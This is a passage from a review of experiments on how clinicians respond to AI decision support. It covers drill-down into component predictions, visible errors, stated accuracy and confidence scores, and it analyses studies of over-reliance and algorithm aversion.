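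## Experiments in which clinicians saw the evidence beneath the advice

Clinicians generally like to see the evidence beneath an AI system's advice, and in some experiments it made them more confident. Few experiments have tested whether it helps them reject wrong advice. It didn't help them do so in the largest one covered here, which had 457 clinicians.

A few of the experiments' interfaces showed clinicians the component predictions beneath the advice. More showed accompanying evidence or feature weights, which indicate how much each measurement or part of an image influenced a prediction.

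### Intermediate findings and estimated treatment values

Rong and colleagues' chest X-ray system comes closest to true drill-down, because the model computes its diagnosis from the thirteen findings the clinicians saw. Of the five clinicians, two had more than ten years' experience in radiology and three had less than five. None had used AI in their daily work, and nobody told them how accurate the model was.

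It is unclear whether the findings could have influenced how often they agreed with the diagnosis. According to the description of the procedure, the clinicians first recorded whether they agreed and only then saw the findings. According to the paper's abstract, they saw the findings first. If the procedure is right, the 46.4% agreement rate reflects only the film and the diagnosis, and the slider settings are the only evidence of how clinicians responded to the findings. (The rate corresponds to 13 of 28 readings, so two of the planned thirty seem to be missing.)

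The clinicians changed the score for lung opacity more consistently than any other. On the films the model misdiagnosed, every change to this score went in the same direction. But the clinicians also changed it fairly consistently on the films the model diagnosed correctly. A clinician who rejected diagnoses because of doubt about the opacity score would therefore have rejected many correct ones.

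Treatment advice can have components too. Sivaraman, Bukowski and colleagues (2023), in *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate*, tested a system for treating sepsis with 24 intensive-care clinicians. It used their own version of the AI Clinician, a well-known model that recommends doses of intravenous fluids and of vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure. From the patient's vital signs and laboratory results, the model assigns the patient to one of 750 states. For each state $s$ it has an estimated value $Q(s,a)$ for up to 25 combinations of doses $a$, based on how past patients fared, and it recommends the combination with the highest value:

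$$a^* = \arg\max_a Q(s,a).$$

The state and the values are component predictions, since a different state or different values could produce a different recommendation.

Each clinician thought aloud while deciding on treatment for four patients. They had no AI for the first patient and a one-sentence recommendation for the second. For the third, a chart beside the recommendation showed the five measurements that contributed most to the patient's state. For the fourth, a chart ranked five treatments by estimated value, with colours showing how often clinicians had chosen each for similar patients. That chart combined component predictions (the values) with accompanying evidence (the colours).

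When clinicians saw the chart of measurements instead of only the sentence, they rated the AI 0.83 points more useful on a 7-point scale and said it helped their confidence more, by 1.08 points. But neither their confidence in their own treatment choices nor the choices themselves changed significantly. With either version, they chose what the AI recommended for both fluids and vasopressors about 42% of the time (10 of 24 decisions), compared with 33% (8 of 24) when they hadn't seen the recommendation.

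These counts omit much of how the clinicians responded to the AI. From the recordings, Sivaraman and colleagues found that seven clinicians ignored the AI throughout, three accepted or dismissed each recommendation as a whole, and two always accepted at least part of each recommendation. The other twelve negotiated, for example by taking the advice on fluids but not on vasopressors, or by agreeing with a treatment but postponing it. Most of this negotiation counts as rejection under an agreement rate that requires a match on both treatments.

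The clinicians' comments as they thought aloud also show how they used the charts. One had wanted to restart vasopressors but switched to fluids, partly because the colours showed that few others had restarted them. Another rejected a recommendation after failing to see why a low level of urea in the blood would favour fluids over vasopressors. The chart could not have answered that question because it came from a separate model, which the researchers had trained to predict a patient's state. It explained why the patient belonged to a group, not why a treatment suited that group. Clinicians who see an explanation of one step in a system may mistake it for the reason behind another step.

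The researchers chose moments when the AI's advice differed from what most clinicians had done, and nobody knows which treatment would have been best. The experiment therefore can't show whether clinicians ever relied on the AI too much. Clinicians also saw the four versions in a fixed order, so they always had some practice with the system before they saw the charts.

### Logs of searches and other tools

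An agentic AI system can use tools, such as a literature search or a clinical calculator, before it answers. Because the results can change its answer, they are closer to component predictions than to accompanying evidence.

*Agentic AI Enhances Physician Trust in Clinical Decision Making* (Yan, Fang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a young woman with poorly controlled asthma and a dangerously fast heartbeat. A language model without tools recommended adenosine, the standard first treatment. The same model with tools also began with adenosine, but then searched for its safety in asthma, found a guideline that warned against it, and recommended verapamil instead. A physician reading the log could check the asthma in the patient's history and the warning in the guideline.

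Three physicians from different US health systems judged AI answers to 315 cases, each with an image, drawn mostly from examinations and textbooks. The answers came from OpenAI's o3 model with tools, o3 without tools, and the older GPT-4o. The physicians compared the reasoning logs of the two o3 versions and ranked the final answers of all three systems by how willing they would be to adopt them. They preferred the log from o3 with tools in 84% of cases and ranked that version's answer first in 49%. The most common reason for preferring a log was that it cited literature and guidelines, in 119 of 265 cases.

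Yan and colleagues counted it as over-reliance when a physician ranked a wrong answer first, and as aversion when a physician ranked a correct answer second or third. The totals below are calculated from their percentages.

| | o3 with tools | o3 without tools |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers | 205 | 245 |
| Wrong answers ranked first (over-reliance) | 49 (23.9%) | 67 (27.4%) |
| Correct answers | 110 | 70 |
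| Correct answers not ranked first (aversion) | 5 (4.6%) | 37 (52.9%) |

The two versions hardly differ in over-reliance but seem to differ greatly in aversion, perhaps largely because of the ranking method. Only one answer could be ranked first, so whenever both versions were correct, at least one counted as aversion. The physicians ranked the tool-using version first in 105 of the 110 cases it got right, so the other version rarely came first when both were right. The 52.9% may therefore reflect a preference for one correct answer over another rather than how often physicians would reject a correct answer from a system they used alone.

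Over-reliance, by contrast, may be overcounted. In at least 135 of the 315 cases both versions were wrong, and if GPT-4o was wrong as well, the physician had to rank a wrong answer first. A physician who thought all three answers were bad would still have been recorded as over-relying on one of them.

A convincing log did not guarantee a correct answer. Of the answers physicians ranked first, 49 were wrong, and at least 48 of those came with a log they had preferred, since only one first-ranked answer came with a log they had rejected. The logs did expose some faults, though. In 15 of the 50 cases where physicians rejected the log with tools, they did so because the model had found relevant literature but misapplied it. In another 21, the model repeated itself without making progress, and the physicians found the log unreliable and slow to read.

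The experiment doesn't separate the effect of seeing the tools' results from the effect of better answers, because the tools changed both. It's also uncertain which answers were correct, since the models could name up to five answers and another language model, Gemini 3 Flash, marked a response as correct if it included the reference answer. The researchers collected the answers in June 2025 from models already on the market, so the 34.9% accuracy of the version with tools doesn't show how accurate current models are. Yan and colleagues chose o3 because newer models didn't show the details of their tool use, which would also prevent clinicians from doing this kind of checking.

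### Feature weights and the patient's own record

AICare, a system in use at several Chinese hospitals, lets clinicians explore the data behind a risk prediction. It predicts whether a dialysis patient will die within a year, or whether a woman carrying more than one baby will give birth early. Clinicians see a curve of the predicted risk at each past visit, along with a list of test results and other features, each with its importance as a percentage. Selecting a feature adds its history to the curve. A language model also summarizes the main findings and suggests what to investigate.

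The system predicts risk directly from the data, without component predictions in between, so a clinician who looks beneath the prediction sees only feature weights and raw data. The written summary is accompanying evidence, because the language model writes it from the prediction and the weights.

*Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot* (Zhu, Sui and colleagues, 2026) tested AICare with 16 clinicians, including nurses and medical students. Each assessed ten real, anonymized cases from their specialty, five with AICare and five with a static summary of the same patient data. Nine clinicians started with AICare and seven with the summary.

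| Measure | Clinicians | Without AI | With AICare | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence (1 to 5) | 16 | 3.29 | 3.71 | 0.018 |
| Workload (0 to 100) | 16 | 47.5 | 41.6 | 0.023 |
| Accuracy | 8 | 62.5% | 72.5% | 0.619 |
| Seconds per case | 12 | 113 | 118 | 0.774 |

The clinicians became more confident, but the results don't establish that they became more accurate. With eight clinicians and five cases in each condition, the accuracy figures correspond to 25 and 29 correct assessments out of 40. Even if the assessments were independent, the data would be compatible with a change in accuracy between a fall of about 10 percentage points and a rise of about 30. The results therefore don't rule out that AICare improves accuracy, either.

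The clinicians with AICare were less accurate than the model, which was right on eight of ten test cases. That figure is open to question because the model's published precision, recall and specificity on those cases imply that three of the patients died, whereas the description of the cases lists five deaths for that hospital.

Zhu, Sui and colleagues attribute the rise in confidence to clinicians' ability to verify the AI's evidence. The interviews give this some support, since one physician said that clicking on a point in time to see all the key values increased her trust. But the comparison condition had no AI at all, so the rise might have been just as large if clinicians had seen only the predicted risk. The researchers also included cases that the model got wrong, to observe how clinicians handled disagreement, but they don't report how often clinicians accepted those predictions.

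Seeing the evidence beneath the advice could reduce clinicians' trust as well as raise it. A chief physician noticed that the written summary flagged a disease of the digestive system when the patient's recorded value for it was zero, and said that a doctor can't trust a conclusion that contradicts clinical common sense. Another clinician distrusted the system because they thought it gave too much weight to cystatin C, a marker of kidney function. A third had usually concentrated on albumin and potassium, and said that the weight AICare gave to sodium and parathyroid hormone "opened up my thinking". The interviews don't establish whether the clinicians' or the model's weighting of these markers was better.

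### Marks on medical images

Programs that analyse images often explain a prediction by marking the part of the image that matters. In Rezaeian, Asan and Bayrak (2024), *The Impact of AI Explanations on Clinicians' Trust and Diagnostic Accuracy*, 28 clinicians, mostly radiologists, classified breast images as healthy, benign or malignant. They read ten images without AI, then ten with each of four versions of the AI's advice. The first version gave only a diagnosis, the second added a probability for each class, the third added the tumour's estimated location, and the fourth added areas of high and low confidence in that location. In testing, the system was correct about 81% of the time.

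All four versions made clinicians more accurate than they had been alone, but they did worst with the most detailed ones. Accuracy was about 74% when the AI showed only its diagnosis, about the same when it added probabilities, and about 7 points lower once it showed the location, or about 20 fewer correct diagnoses in the 280 readings per version. Trust did not differ significantly between the versions. With the most detailed one, clinicians also found the AI harder to understand, took longer, and agreed with it slightly less.

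This isn't strong evidence that showing the location did harm. All the clinicians saw the versions in the same order, so they may have been tired by the end. The paper also doesn't describe rotating the sets of images. If the AI was wrong more often on the later images, clinicians who relied on it as much as before would have become less accurate. Rezaeian and colleagues report accuracy and average agreement, but not how often clinicians accepted wrong advice, which would have helped to distinguish these possibilities.

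It is also unclear whether the location was a component prediction. One neural network outlined the tumour and another classified the image, and the paper leaves open whether the classifier used the outline. If it didn't, the outline was accompanying evidence.

The systematic review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful* describes a similar experiment with brain scans. Thirty-five neurosurgeons read 25 scans, first alone, then with an AI prediction, and then with a map of the regions that had influenced the prediction. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with the prediction and to 88.5% with the map. The last increase, about seven readings in 875, was not statistically significant.

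*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) is the best test of whether such explanations expose errors. It was a randomized trial of hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. According to The Hospitalist, a publication for hospital doctors, 226 participants saw AI predictions with explanations and 231 saw predictions without. Each participant assessed nine written cases of acute respiratory failure for pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, a long-term narrowing of the airways.

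Jabbour and colleagues showed clinicians predictions from a standard model and from models they had deliberately biased. Clinicians' accuracy rose by 4.4% from baseline when they saw the standard model's predictions with explanations, and fell by 11.3% when they saw biased predictions. The researchers found that explanations did not mitigate this harm.

University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes how the on-screen explanations showed the flaw by highlighting irrelevant information, such as low bone density in patients over 80. A clinician who noticed that a diagnosis of lung disease was based on bone density had good reason to disregard it. Either many clinicians didn't notice or understand the highlighting, or they did and still found the diagnosis plausible. This is a serious problem for any design that depends on users spotting faults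 in the lower levels without help.

*Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* reports a more favourable result. Explanations raised accuracy, but the researchers tested only cases in which the advice was correct. When the advice is correct, an explanation can raise accuracy simply by making people accept it more often. The researchers acknowledge that the effects may differ when the advice is wrong.

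### Whether the evidence could settle the answer

Fok and Weld's argument about verification predicts most of these results. In the breast cancer experiment, a radiologist could look at the marked spot and confirm that there was a lump, which would distinguish a tumour from healthy tissue. But the location alone doesn't show whether the tumour is benign or malignant. In Jabbour and colleagues' trial, a highlighted bone discredited the model's reasons without revealing the correct diagnosis, so even a clinician who noticed this had to work it out alone.

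The AICare clinicians could verify from the record that a blood test result had fallen, but they could not tell from it whether the patient would die within a year. Many of them checked whether the model's reasoning was plausible given medical knowledge. If the reasoning behind wrong predictions looks as plausible as the reasoning behind right ones, this check will make people more confident without making them more accurate. This is one possible explanation of the AICare results.

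Clinicians could, however, compare AICare's written summary directly with the patient's data. The physician who caught the invented digestive disease did so from the zero in the record, without needing any special insight into the model. In the asthma case, the patient's history and the guideline were also available to check. These two examples suggest that drill-down may be more useful for statements about what a record or a guideline contains than for forecasts, but neither study measured how often clinicians caught such errors.

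In the sepsis experiment, much of the evidence that could settle a disagreement was outside the computer. Eleven of the 24 clinicians said they would want to examine the patient further, for instance by raising the patient's legs to see how the circulation responded or by using ultrasound. One said he or she would do exactly this if the AI disagreed about how much fluid to give. Others would give some fluid and check the patient again within an hour or two. An estimated treatment value can't replace such a test, but an interface could suggest the test when the clinician and system disagree.

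These experiments fit the pattern in Fok and Weld's table, but they add only failures to it. None of them gave clinicians evidence that could fully settle the answer and then measured how well they rejected wrong advice, so clinicians might still do well with such evidence.

### Experience and time

Earlier studies that Sivaraman and colleagues review found that experienced clinicians often dismiss AI advice regardless of its quality, while novices rely too much on bad advice. One might expect experienced clinicians to make better use of the predictions beneath the advice, since they know what the findings should look like.

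In the AICare study, senior clinicians hovered over points on the risk curve an average of 2.1 times, compared with 0.6 for juniors, and moved more often between the patient's history and current results. Seniors' accuracy rose from 56% without AICare to 80% with it, while juniors' fell from 73% to 60%. Zhu, Sui and colleagues suggest that seniors tested the system's logic and juniors used it as a framework for their own analysis.

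The samples are too small to support that. The accuracy figures come from five seniors and three juniors, and neither change was statistically significant. The juniors' accuracy fell by two assessments out of 15. The hovering figures come from nine seniors and three juniors, and a person may hover over a chart out of curiosity or confusion. It is also unclear who the juniors were, because the paper defines them as having no more than five years' experience but lists only one such person among the eight whose accuracy it reports.

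Rezaeian and colleagues found no significant relationship between experience and accuracy, trust or agreement with the AI. Participants over 55 rated the system as more accurate than younger participants did, but did not agree with it significantly more. With 28 participants, the experiment could have missed a moderate effect, but the result is still a reason not to assume that experience protects clinicians from bad advice.

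None of these three studies describes a time limit, and the AICare sessions took place in a quiet office, so the studies are weak evidence about a crowded clinic or a night shift. With AICare, seniors took an average of 132 seconds per case, 18 more than without it, and juniors took 75 seconds instead of 111. Neither difference was significant. If the seniors' 18-second increase is real, it would add nine minutes to a clinic of 30 patients. A clinician running late could save that time by reading only the risk score, and the experiments don't show how many would.

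### Whether any experiment isolates drill-down

None of these experiments isolated drill-down by giving two groups the same predictions and letting only one group open the components beneath them.

| Experiment | Evidence beneath the advice | Comparison | Response to wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | Component predictions | None | Reported only for the slider settings |
| Sepsis treatment | Feature weights, then component predictions with accompanying evidence | Recommendation alone, in a fixed order | Not measurable, because the best treatment was unknown |
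| Tool logs | Tool results and written reasoning | Different answers from a model without tools | Measured by ranking |
| AICare | Feature weights, raw data and a written summary | No AI | Not reported |
| Breast images | Probabilities and tumour location | Diagnosis alone, in a fixed order | Not reported |
| Biased AI | Highlighted image regions | Prediction alone, in randomized groups | Measured by accuracy |

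The trial with biased AI has the strongest design, because the researchers randomized who saw explanations and controlled when the advice was bad. But the explanations were highlighted regions, not predictions the model had used to reach its diagnosis. The sepsis experiment compared the recommendation alone with the recommendation plus component predictions, but the predictions appeared automatically and the researchers couldn't grade the decisions.

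Of the studies of these interfaces, only AICare's recorded what clinicians chose to open. This matters because clinicians who open the lower levels may differ from those who don't. If clinicians tend to look only when they already doubt a prediction, they will reject more of the predictions they inspect even if they learn nothing from the lower levels. Comparing opened cases with unopened ones would then make drill-down seem more effective than it is. Assigning access at random avoids this, provided that the results include everyone, whether or not they opened anything.

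The AICare study could have come close by adding a third condition in which clinicians saw only the risk score, but it would also have needed many more assessments. An 80% chance of detecting a rise in accuracy from 62.5% to 72.5% requires about 340 independent assessments in each condition, or 68 clinicians with five cases each. AICare's accuracy analysis included eight clinicians.

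## Experiments on visible errors and stated uncertainty

Clinicians who can see the predictions beneath a summary can spot mistakes that the summary alone would hide. This may teach them where the system fails and when to doubt it. It may also make them abandon a system that is still more accurate than they are. The designers of CORE-MI worried about such a loss of confidence in 2017.

People who learn from a system's errors should trust it less only for the kinds of case it gets wrong, whereas aversion to errors should lower their trust in all cases. Most of the experiments below record only one overall rating, or one choice between using the system and not using it, so they can detect a general fall in trust but not one limited to certain kinds of case.

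### Errors with and without a reason

In *The role of trust in automation reliance*, Dzindolet, Peterson and colleagues (2003) ran three studies in which Cameron University students used an automated aid to help them decide whether slides of terrain showed a camouflaged soldier. The students initially considered the aid trustworthy. After seeing it make errors, they distrusted even reliable aids, unless the researchers had explained why the aid might err. Students given this explanation trusted the aid more and relied on it more, even when that trust was unwarranted.

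The reason therefore seems to have led students to excuse the aid's errors as much as it helped them understand those errors. It could have made their trust more specific only if it had helped them recognize the slides on which the aid was likely to fail. A therapist who learns that CORE-MI often misses one-word replies can discount its counts of "uh huh" and keep using its counts of open questions. If she learns only that speech recognition is difficult, she has a reason to forgive errors but cannot predict them.

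Seeing an aid make an error can also reduce complacency, or failure to check its advice. Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey had participants supervise a simulated process with an aid that identified faults, and varied how long each group worked before the aid failed. Failures affected trust and complacency more than correct recommendations did. Clinicians who have stopped checking what lies behind a score might therefore benefit from seeing it be wrong once. But the finding again concerns how vigilant people are in general, not whether they know where to direct their vigilance.

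### Abandoning a better forecaster

*Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) is the best-known evidence for the pessimistic view and gave the phenomenon its name. In three of its five studies, participants and a statistical model forecast how well real business students had done, using the same information from the students' applications. In the other two, participants and a model ranked US states by their number of departing airline passengers.

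The first study, which shows how the experiments worked, divided 361 people into four groups. One group made 15 practice forecasts of students' percentiles and learned the true result after each one. A second saw the model's forecasts and the true results, a third did both, and a fourth skipped the practice. All of them then chose whether their own forecasts or the model's would determine their pay for ten more students, at a dollar for each forecast within five percentiles of the truth.

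The model forecast better than people in every study. Its forecasts of the students' success correlated with the results at 0.53, compared with 0.16 for people's forecasts, and on the airline task people's average error was nearly twice the model's. Yet in all four studies that varied what participants saw, those who had seen the model perform were less likely to choose it. This included participants who had seen it forecast better than they did, although in one of the four studies the difference for that subgroup could have been due to chance (p = 0.11). The same happened when participants chose between the model and another person, so pride in their own forecasts can't be the whole explanation.

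Confidence ratings from the first study, on a scale from 1 to 5, show where the change occurred:

| Seen during practice | Confidence in the model | Confidence in own forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 3.04 | 2.70 |
| Own forecasts | 3.17 | 2.47 |
| Model's forecasts | 2.49 | 2.60 |
| Both | 2.63 | 2.66 |

Participants lost confidence in the model after seeing its errors, but seeing their own larger errors didn't significantly lower their confidence in themselves. Across the studies, most people who were equally confident in the model's forecasts and the human forecasts chose the human ones.

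People who had seen the model's errors had less confidence in it, and their opinion of it may have been more accurate than that of people who hadn't. The researchers had described the model as sophisticated, but it missed by about 22 percentiles on average. It would have earned participants $1.78 out of a possible $10, so it was within five percentiles of the truth less than one time in five. The people who had seen its errors went wrong when they compared it with themselves, since their own forecasts would have earned $1.38. A clinician can make the same mistake after opening the lower levels, because the interface shows her the system's errors but not her own.

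In the business-school studies, the choice also applied to all ten forecasts. Even participants who had worked out which students the model misjudged couldn't overrule it for only those students, as a clinician could with individual patients. In a later paper, *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, the same researchers found that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify its forecasts even slightly.

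Later research suggests that algorithm aversion is less universal than it first appeared. *Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors* (2025) reviews evidence of both aversion and algorithm appreciation, in which people follow advice more readily when they think it comes from an algorithm rather than a person. Which one occurs depends on the context, and aversion is often stronger among experts in the field. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency* (2025) reviews research linking aversion to subjective or emotional tasks. Together, these findings suggest that an experienced therapist would be quicker than the average participant to reject an empathy score.

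### Stated and observed accuracy

A hospital could tell clinicians how accurate a system is instead of leaving them to judge from the errors they happen to see. In *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models* (2019), Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach ran large randomized experiments with lay people, varying both the accuracy they claimed for a model on test data and the accuracy participants observed. They measured trust with ratings and with how often people changed their own predictions to match the model's. They found that both accuracies affected trust, and that the effect of the stated accuracy could change with what people observed.

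Rechkemmer and Yin (2022), in *When Confidence Meets Accuracy*, added the model's confidence in each prediction. According to the summary in *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026), stated confidence influenced whether people believed a prediction was correct, but observed accuracy had a stronger effect on whether they accepted it.

People may be right to trust what they have seen over the accuracy measured on the developer's test data, which may not hold for their own patients. But a few cases are a poor sample. If the X-ray program is right on 80% of films, about one radiologist in five will see it get 14 or fewer of the first 20 right, and may conclude that the software is bad. A radiologist who sees it get 19 of the 20 right may trust it too much.

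Stating an AI's accuracy can also fail to calibrate people's trust in it. In an experiment on detecting deception, *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models* (2018) found that any statement of accuracy raised people's trust, even a claim of 50%, which is no better than guessing between two answers. Expressing the 50% as a frequency removed nearly all of this effect. Participants in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) learned that an AI had been right about 76% of the time, but were right only 49.8% of the time after seeing its answers. They would have done much better by accepting every answer if the AI was about as accurate on the test questions as it had been in the past. The odds that they would switch to a conflicting recommendation were 42% lower for each additional point of confidence in their initial answer.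 Explanations then raised their confidence without raising their accuracy.

### Early errors and expertise

The order in which errors appear also affects trust. *The Role of Domain Expertise in User Trust* (Nourani, King and Ragan, 2020) compared people with more and less knowledge of a subject who saw a system's errors early or late. Early errors gave the more knowledgeable users a bad first impression, which lowered their trust for the rest of the session. Knowledgeable users who saw correct outputs first adjusted their trust as they went along. Novices relied on the system too much because they knew too little to recognize its errors.

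The result for novices shows that the phrase "visible error" is ambiguous. A wrong label is visible on the screen, but a novice may not notice that it is wrong. Novices may therefore neither learn from errors nor be put off by them. Experts can do either, and the first few cases may influence which happens.

A clinic can choose which cases staff see first in training, though not which patients come in first. Nourani and colleagues' results favour starting with correct outputs, at least for experienced staff, and introducing errors afterwards. Ending the training before showing any errors would be risky, since novices may not notice later errors on their own.

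Even experts may do worse when they reject a system. Dietvorst and colleagues cite a 1986 experiment by Arkes, Dawes and Christensen in which people who knew more about the subject relied less on an algorithm's forecasts and performed worse as a result.

### Disclosing a medical AI's limitations

Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, tested whether an advance warning improves calibration. They recruited 418 lay people in the UK to evaluate an AI that classified photographs of skin lesions as melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, or harmless moles.

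All participants received a general introduction. One group saw no example predictions. A second saw examples where the AI was confident, a third saw examples where it was unconfident, and a fourth saw one of each. The fifth group also saw one of each, and learned that slightly rotating, blurring or brightening a photograph could greatly change the AI's output even though the lesion was the same.

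Each participant then evaluated 15 cases. They saw a melanoma score from 0 to 100 beside the photograph, along with a map of the pixels that had influenced the score and a reliability score for how closely the image resembled the training data. The two scores could conflict, as in one case with a melanoma score of 98 and a reliability score of only 11. Participants rated how much they trusted the prediction and how trustworthy it was, and estimated its accuracy. The researchers measured calibration as the distance between these ratings and the AI's actual performance.

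The warning had little effect. It changed some ratings of individual cases compared with the group that saw no examples, but not consistently. It had no significant effect on a general trust questionnaire once the researchers controlled for differences between participants. The warned group barely differed from the groups that saw examples.

Ventura and colleagues conclude that the cases people saw mattered far more than the introduction. Each participant saw one of five sets of cases, and the set explained about 31% of the variation in the calibration of trust ratings, compared with about 3% for the introduction. But much of that 31% may come from how the researchers calculated calibration. If everyone rated their trust at 70% regardless of the cases, people would appear perfectly calibrated on a set where the AI was right 70% of the time and 20 points off on a set where it was right 90%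 of the time. For the raw trust ratings, the sets and the introduction explained similar shares of the variation, 6.4% and 5.4%.

The finding that people did not become better calibrated over the 15 cases is also weak. The researchers couldn't fit a reliable model of how calibration changed over time. More importantly, participants had little to learn from. They had no medical training and weren't told the correct diagnoses, so they could notice that the melanoma and reliability scores conflicted, but seldom that the AI was wrong.

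This limits how far the results apply to clinicians. A dermatologist can form her own opinion of a lesion, so she would recognize some of the errors. She could also act on the warning, for example by retaking a blurred photograph. And she would make a decision about a patient, whereas these participants only gave ratings. The study is better evidence about people using a skin-cancer app at home. A measurement problem may still carry over to clinicians. The ratings of trust, trustworthiness and accuracy had correlations between 0.87 and 0.93, so asking all three questions added little information beyond asking one.

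### Confidence scores

A clinician can use a confidence score to decide when to be wary of the system's advice, even before she has seen it make an error. The score can help only if the system is right more often when its confidence is high than when it is low.

Suppose the X-ray program marks 60 of 100 films as high-confidence and 40 as low-confidence. It is right on 80 films in all, but the score may or may not show which:

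| | Films | Right, if the score tracks accuracy | Right, if it does not |
|---|---|---|---|
| High confidence | 60 | 57 | 48 |
| Low confidence | 40 | 23 | 32 |

A radiologist accepts the program's diagnosis on high-confidence films and reads the rest herself, getting 70% of them, or 28 films, right. If the confidence score tracks accuracy, the program gets 57 of the high-confidence films right, for a total of $57 + 28 = 85$. If it doesn't, the program gets 48 right, the total falls to $48 + 28 = 76$, and she would have done better to accept all of the program's diagnoses.

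Even with an informative score, she gains from taking over the low-confidence films only if she is more accurate on them than the program, which here means being right on more than 57.5% of them. If those films are difficult for her too, and she is right on only 55% of them, the total is $57 + 22 = 79$, one fewer than if she had accepted everything.

This is the usual explanation for a well-known 2020 result from Zhang and colleagues. *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (2025) reports that showing people a confidence score with each prediction helped them calibrate their trust but was not enough to improve their joint decisions with the model. Explanations of individual predictions had no noticeable effect on calibration. According to *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration*, people accepted high-confidence recommendations more often, as they should, but struggled with the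 same cases as the AI. Their trust had better resolution, but when they doubted the system, they had no better answer of their own.

A score doesn't have to be numerically accurate to be informative. Suppose the program displays 99% for the high-confidence films and 90% for the others. Both figures are too high, but a radiologist who had learned the pattern could treat "90%" as a warning. One who took it literally would accept the diagnosis, because 90% is higher than her own accuracy. A program that displayed 80% for every film would be correct about its average accuracy but wouldn't help her judge any particular film. *Learning to Trust* (2026) includes a condition with an extreme case of an inaccurate but informative score, a reversed one where the AI is more likely to be right when it reports low confidence. Anyone who discovered the reversal could use that score as effectively as a normal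 one.

In practice, confidence scores are often unreliable. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) notes that neural networks can be confident and wrong, or unconfident and right. In its experiment, the AI's confidence did not strongly predict whether people switched to its answer, and the effect of confidence varied considerably with the quality of the explanation. The paper also cites a more encouraging medical study by Tschandl and colleagues (2020), which found that diagnostic accuracy was higher when AI assistance included confidence scores than when it did not.

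People also respond to an AI's stated certainty when it is uninformative. In the fact-checking experiment by Warren and colleagues, the AI was equally likely to be right whether its stated certainty was high or low. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* reports confidence ratings from what appears to be the same experiment. On a scale from 1 to 7, participants were about 0.25 points more confident in their decisions when the AI's certainty was high, but only about 0.14 points more confident when its advice was correct.

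Changing how confident a system sounds can change how much people rely on it without helping them tell right advice from wrong. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* describes an experiment in which hedged answers lowered people's confidence and acceptance but did not improve their accuracy. *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* cites a 2022 study in which exaggerating an AI's confidence made people more accurate. That is plausible where people use too little advice, as Berger and colleagues found they generally do. Exaggerating confidence would still be a bad policy in a clinic, because clinicians would also accept more wrong advice and could no longer use the confidence score as a warning.

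### Harmless errors in the lower levels

A therapist who opens a CORE-MI report may notice within seconds that the transcript contains a garbled sentence. Although such errors barely affected the empathy score, she might conclude that a program that transcribes speech poorly can't rate empathy accurately either.

No published experiment appears to have tested whether an obvious but harmless low-level error lowers trust in a sound summary. The closest example involving a clinician is the physician who distrusted AICare's written summary because it mentioned a digestive disease that the patient didn't have. The mistake couldn't have affected the risk prediction, which came before the summary. But this was one remark, and nobody recorded whether the physician then gave the prediction less weight.

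Experiments on target detection also suggest that people lose trust in an aid when it fails at something they find easy. Recognizing a common word is very easy for people, so a misheard word may reduce trust more than a wrong empathy score, which is hard to refute. In those experiments, however, the errors on easy tasks were in the advice itself.

Some evidence points the other way. *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust* (2019) compared classifiers with accuracies of 3%, 76% and 97%, and varied how faithfully the explanations reflected the model's reasoning. Trust depended more on accuracy than on the explanations. For the 97% classifier, the average trust rating was 2.7 with both high-fidelity and low-fidelity explanations. This suggests that people may overlook a poor lower level if they can see that the conclusions are good. A therapist usually can't see whether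 an empathy score is accurate, so the transcript may be the only part of the report she can judge.

People may also miss errors in the lower levels. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues (2021), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, found that showing people a simple model's workings made them less able to detect and correct its large mistakes, apparently because they had too much information. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) cites a study in which exposing the steps of a language model's decision process made users more critical but also overloaded them, and users and the AI together did no better.

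How much a garbled sentence should lower her trust depends on how often garbled sentences occur beneath right and wrong scores:

$$\frac{P(\text{right} \mid \text{garbled})}{P(\text{wrong} \mid \text{garbled})} = \frac{P(\text{right})}{P(\text{wrong})} \times \frac{P(\text{garbled} \mid \text{right})}{P(\text{garbled} \mid \text{wrong})}.$$

CORE-MI's speech recognizer got about a third of the words wrong. If its errors were spread evenly, a 20-word passage would have no errors with probability $(2/3)^{20}$, or about 0.0003. Nearly every passage would therefore contain an error whether the score is right or wrong. This makes the last fraction close to 1, so seeing an error should not change how much the therapist trusts this score.

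That reasoning requires her to know how many errors are normal. If she expected a nearly perfect transcript, the first garbled sentence gives her good reason to think less of the whole system. A note beside the transcript could tell her the usual error rate and which scores it barely affects. Dzindolet and colleagues' results suggest that such a note would preserve her trust, but might do so even when the score is wrong. The note would have to distinguish between scores, because transcript errors harmed the evocation and collaboration scores more than the empathy score.

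A direct test would give therapists the same session scores with either a clean transcript or one containing errors that don't affect the scores. Half the scores would be right and half wrong, according to human raters. If therapists accepted fewer scores of both kinds when the transcript contained errors, the errors would have lowered their trust without helping them tell right scores from wrong ones. A third group could see the transcript with errors and the note about normal error rates, which would show whether the note prevents the loss of trust and whether it also leads therapists to accept more wrong scores.

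## Experiments on letting users correct the system

Some systems let a clinician correct mistakes she finds in the predictions beneath a summary. What she can learn about the system by doing so depends on what it does with her corrections.

### What happens to a correction

In the earlier example, a radiologist sees that the X-ray program diagnosed pneumonia because it mistook a skin fold for an opacity.

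If she can only override the final advice, she records "normal" and learns nothing more about the program unless she later finds out whether she or the program was right.

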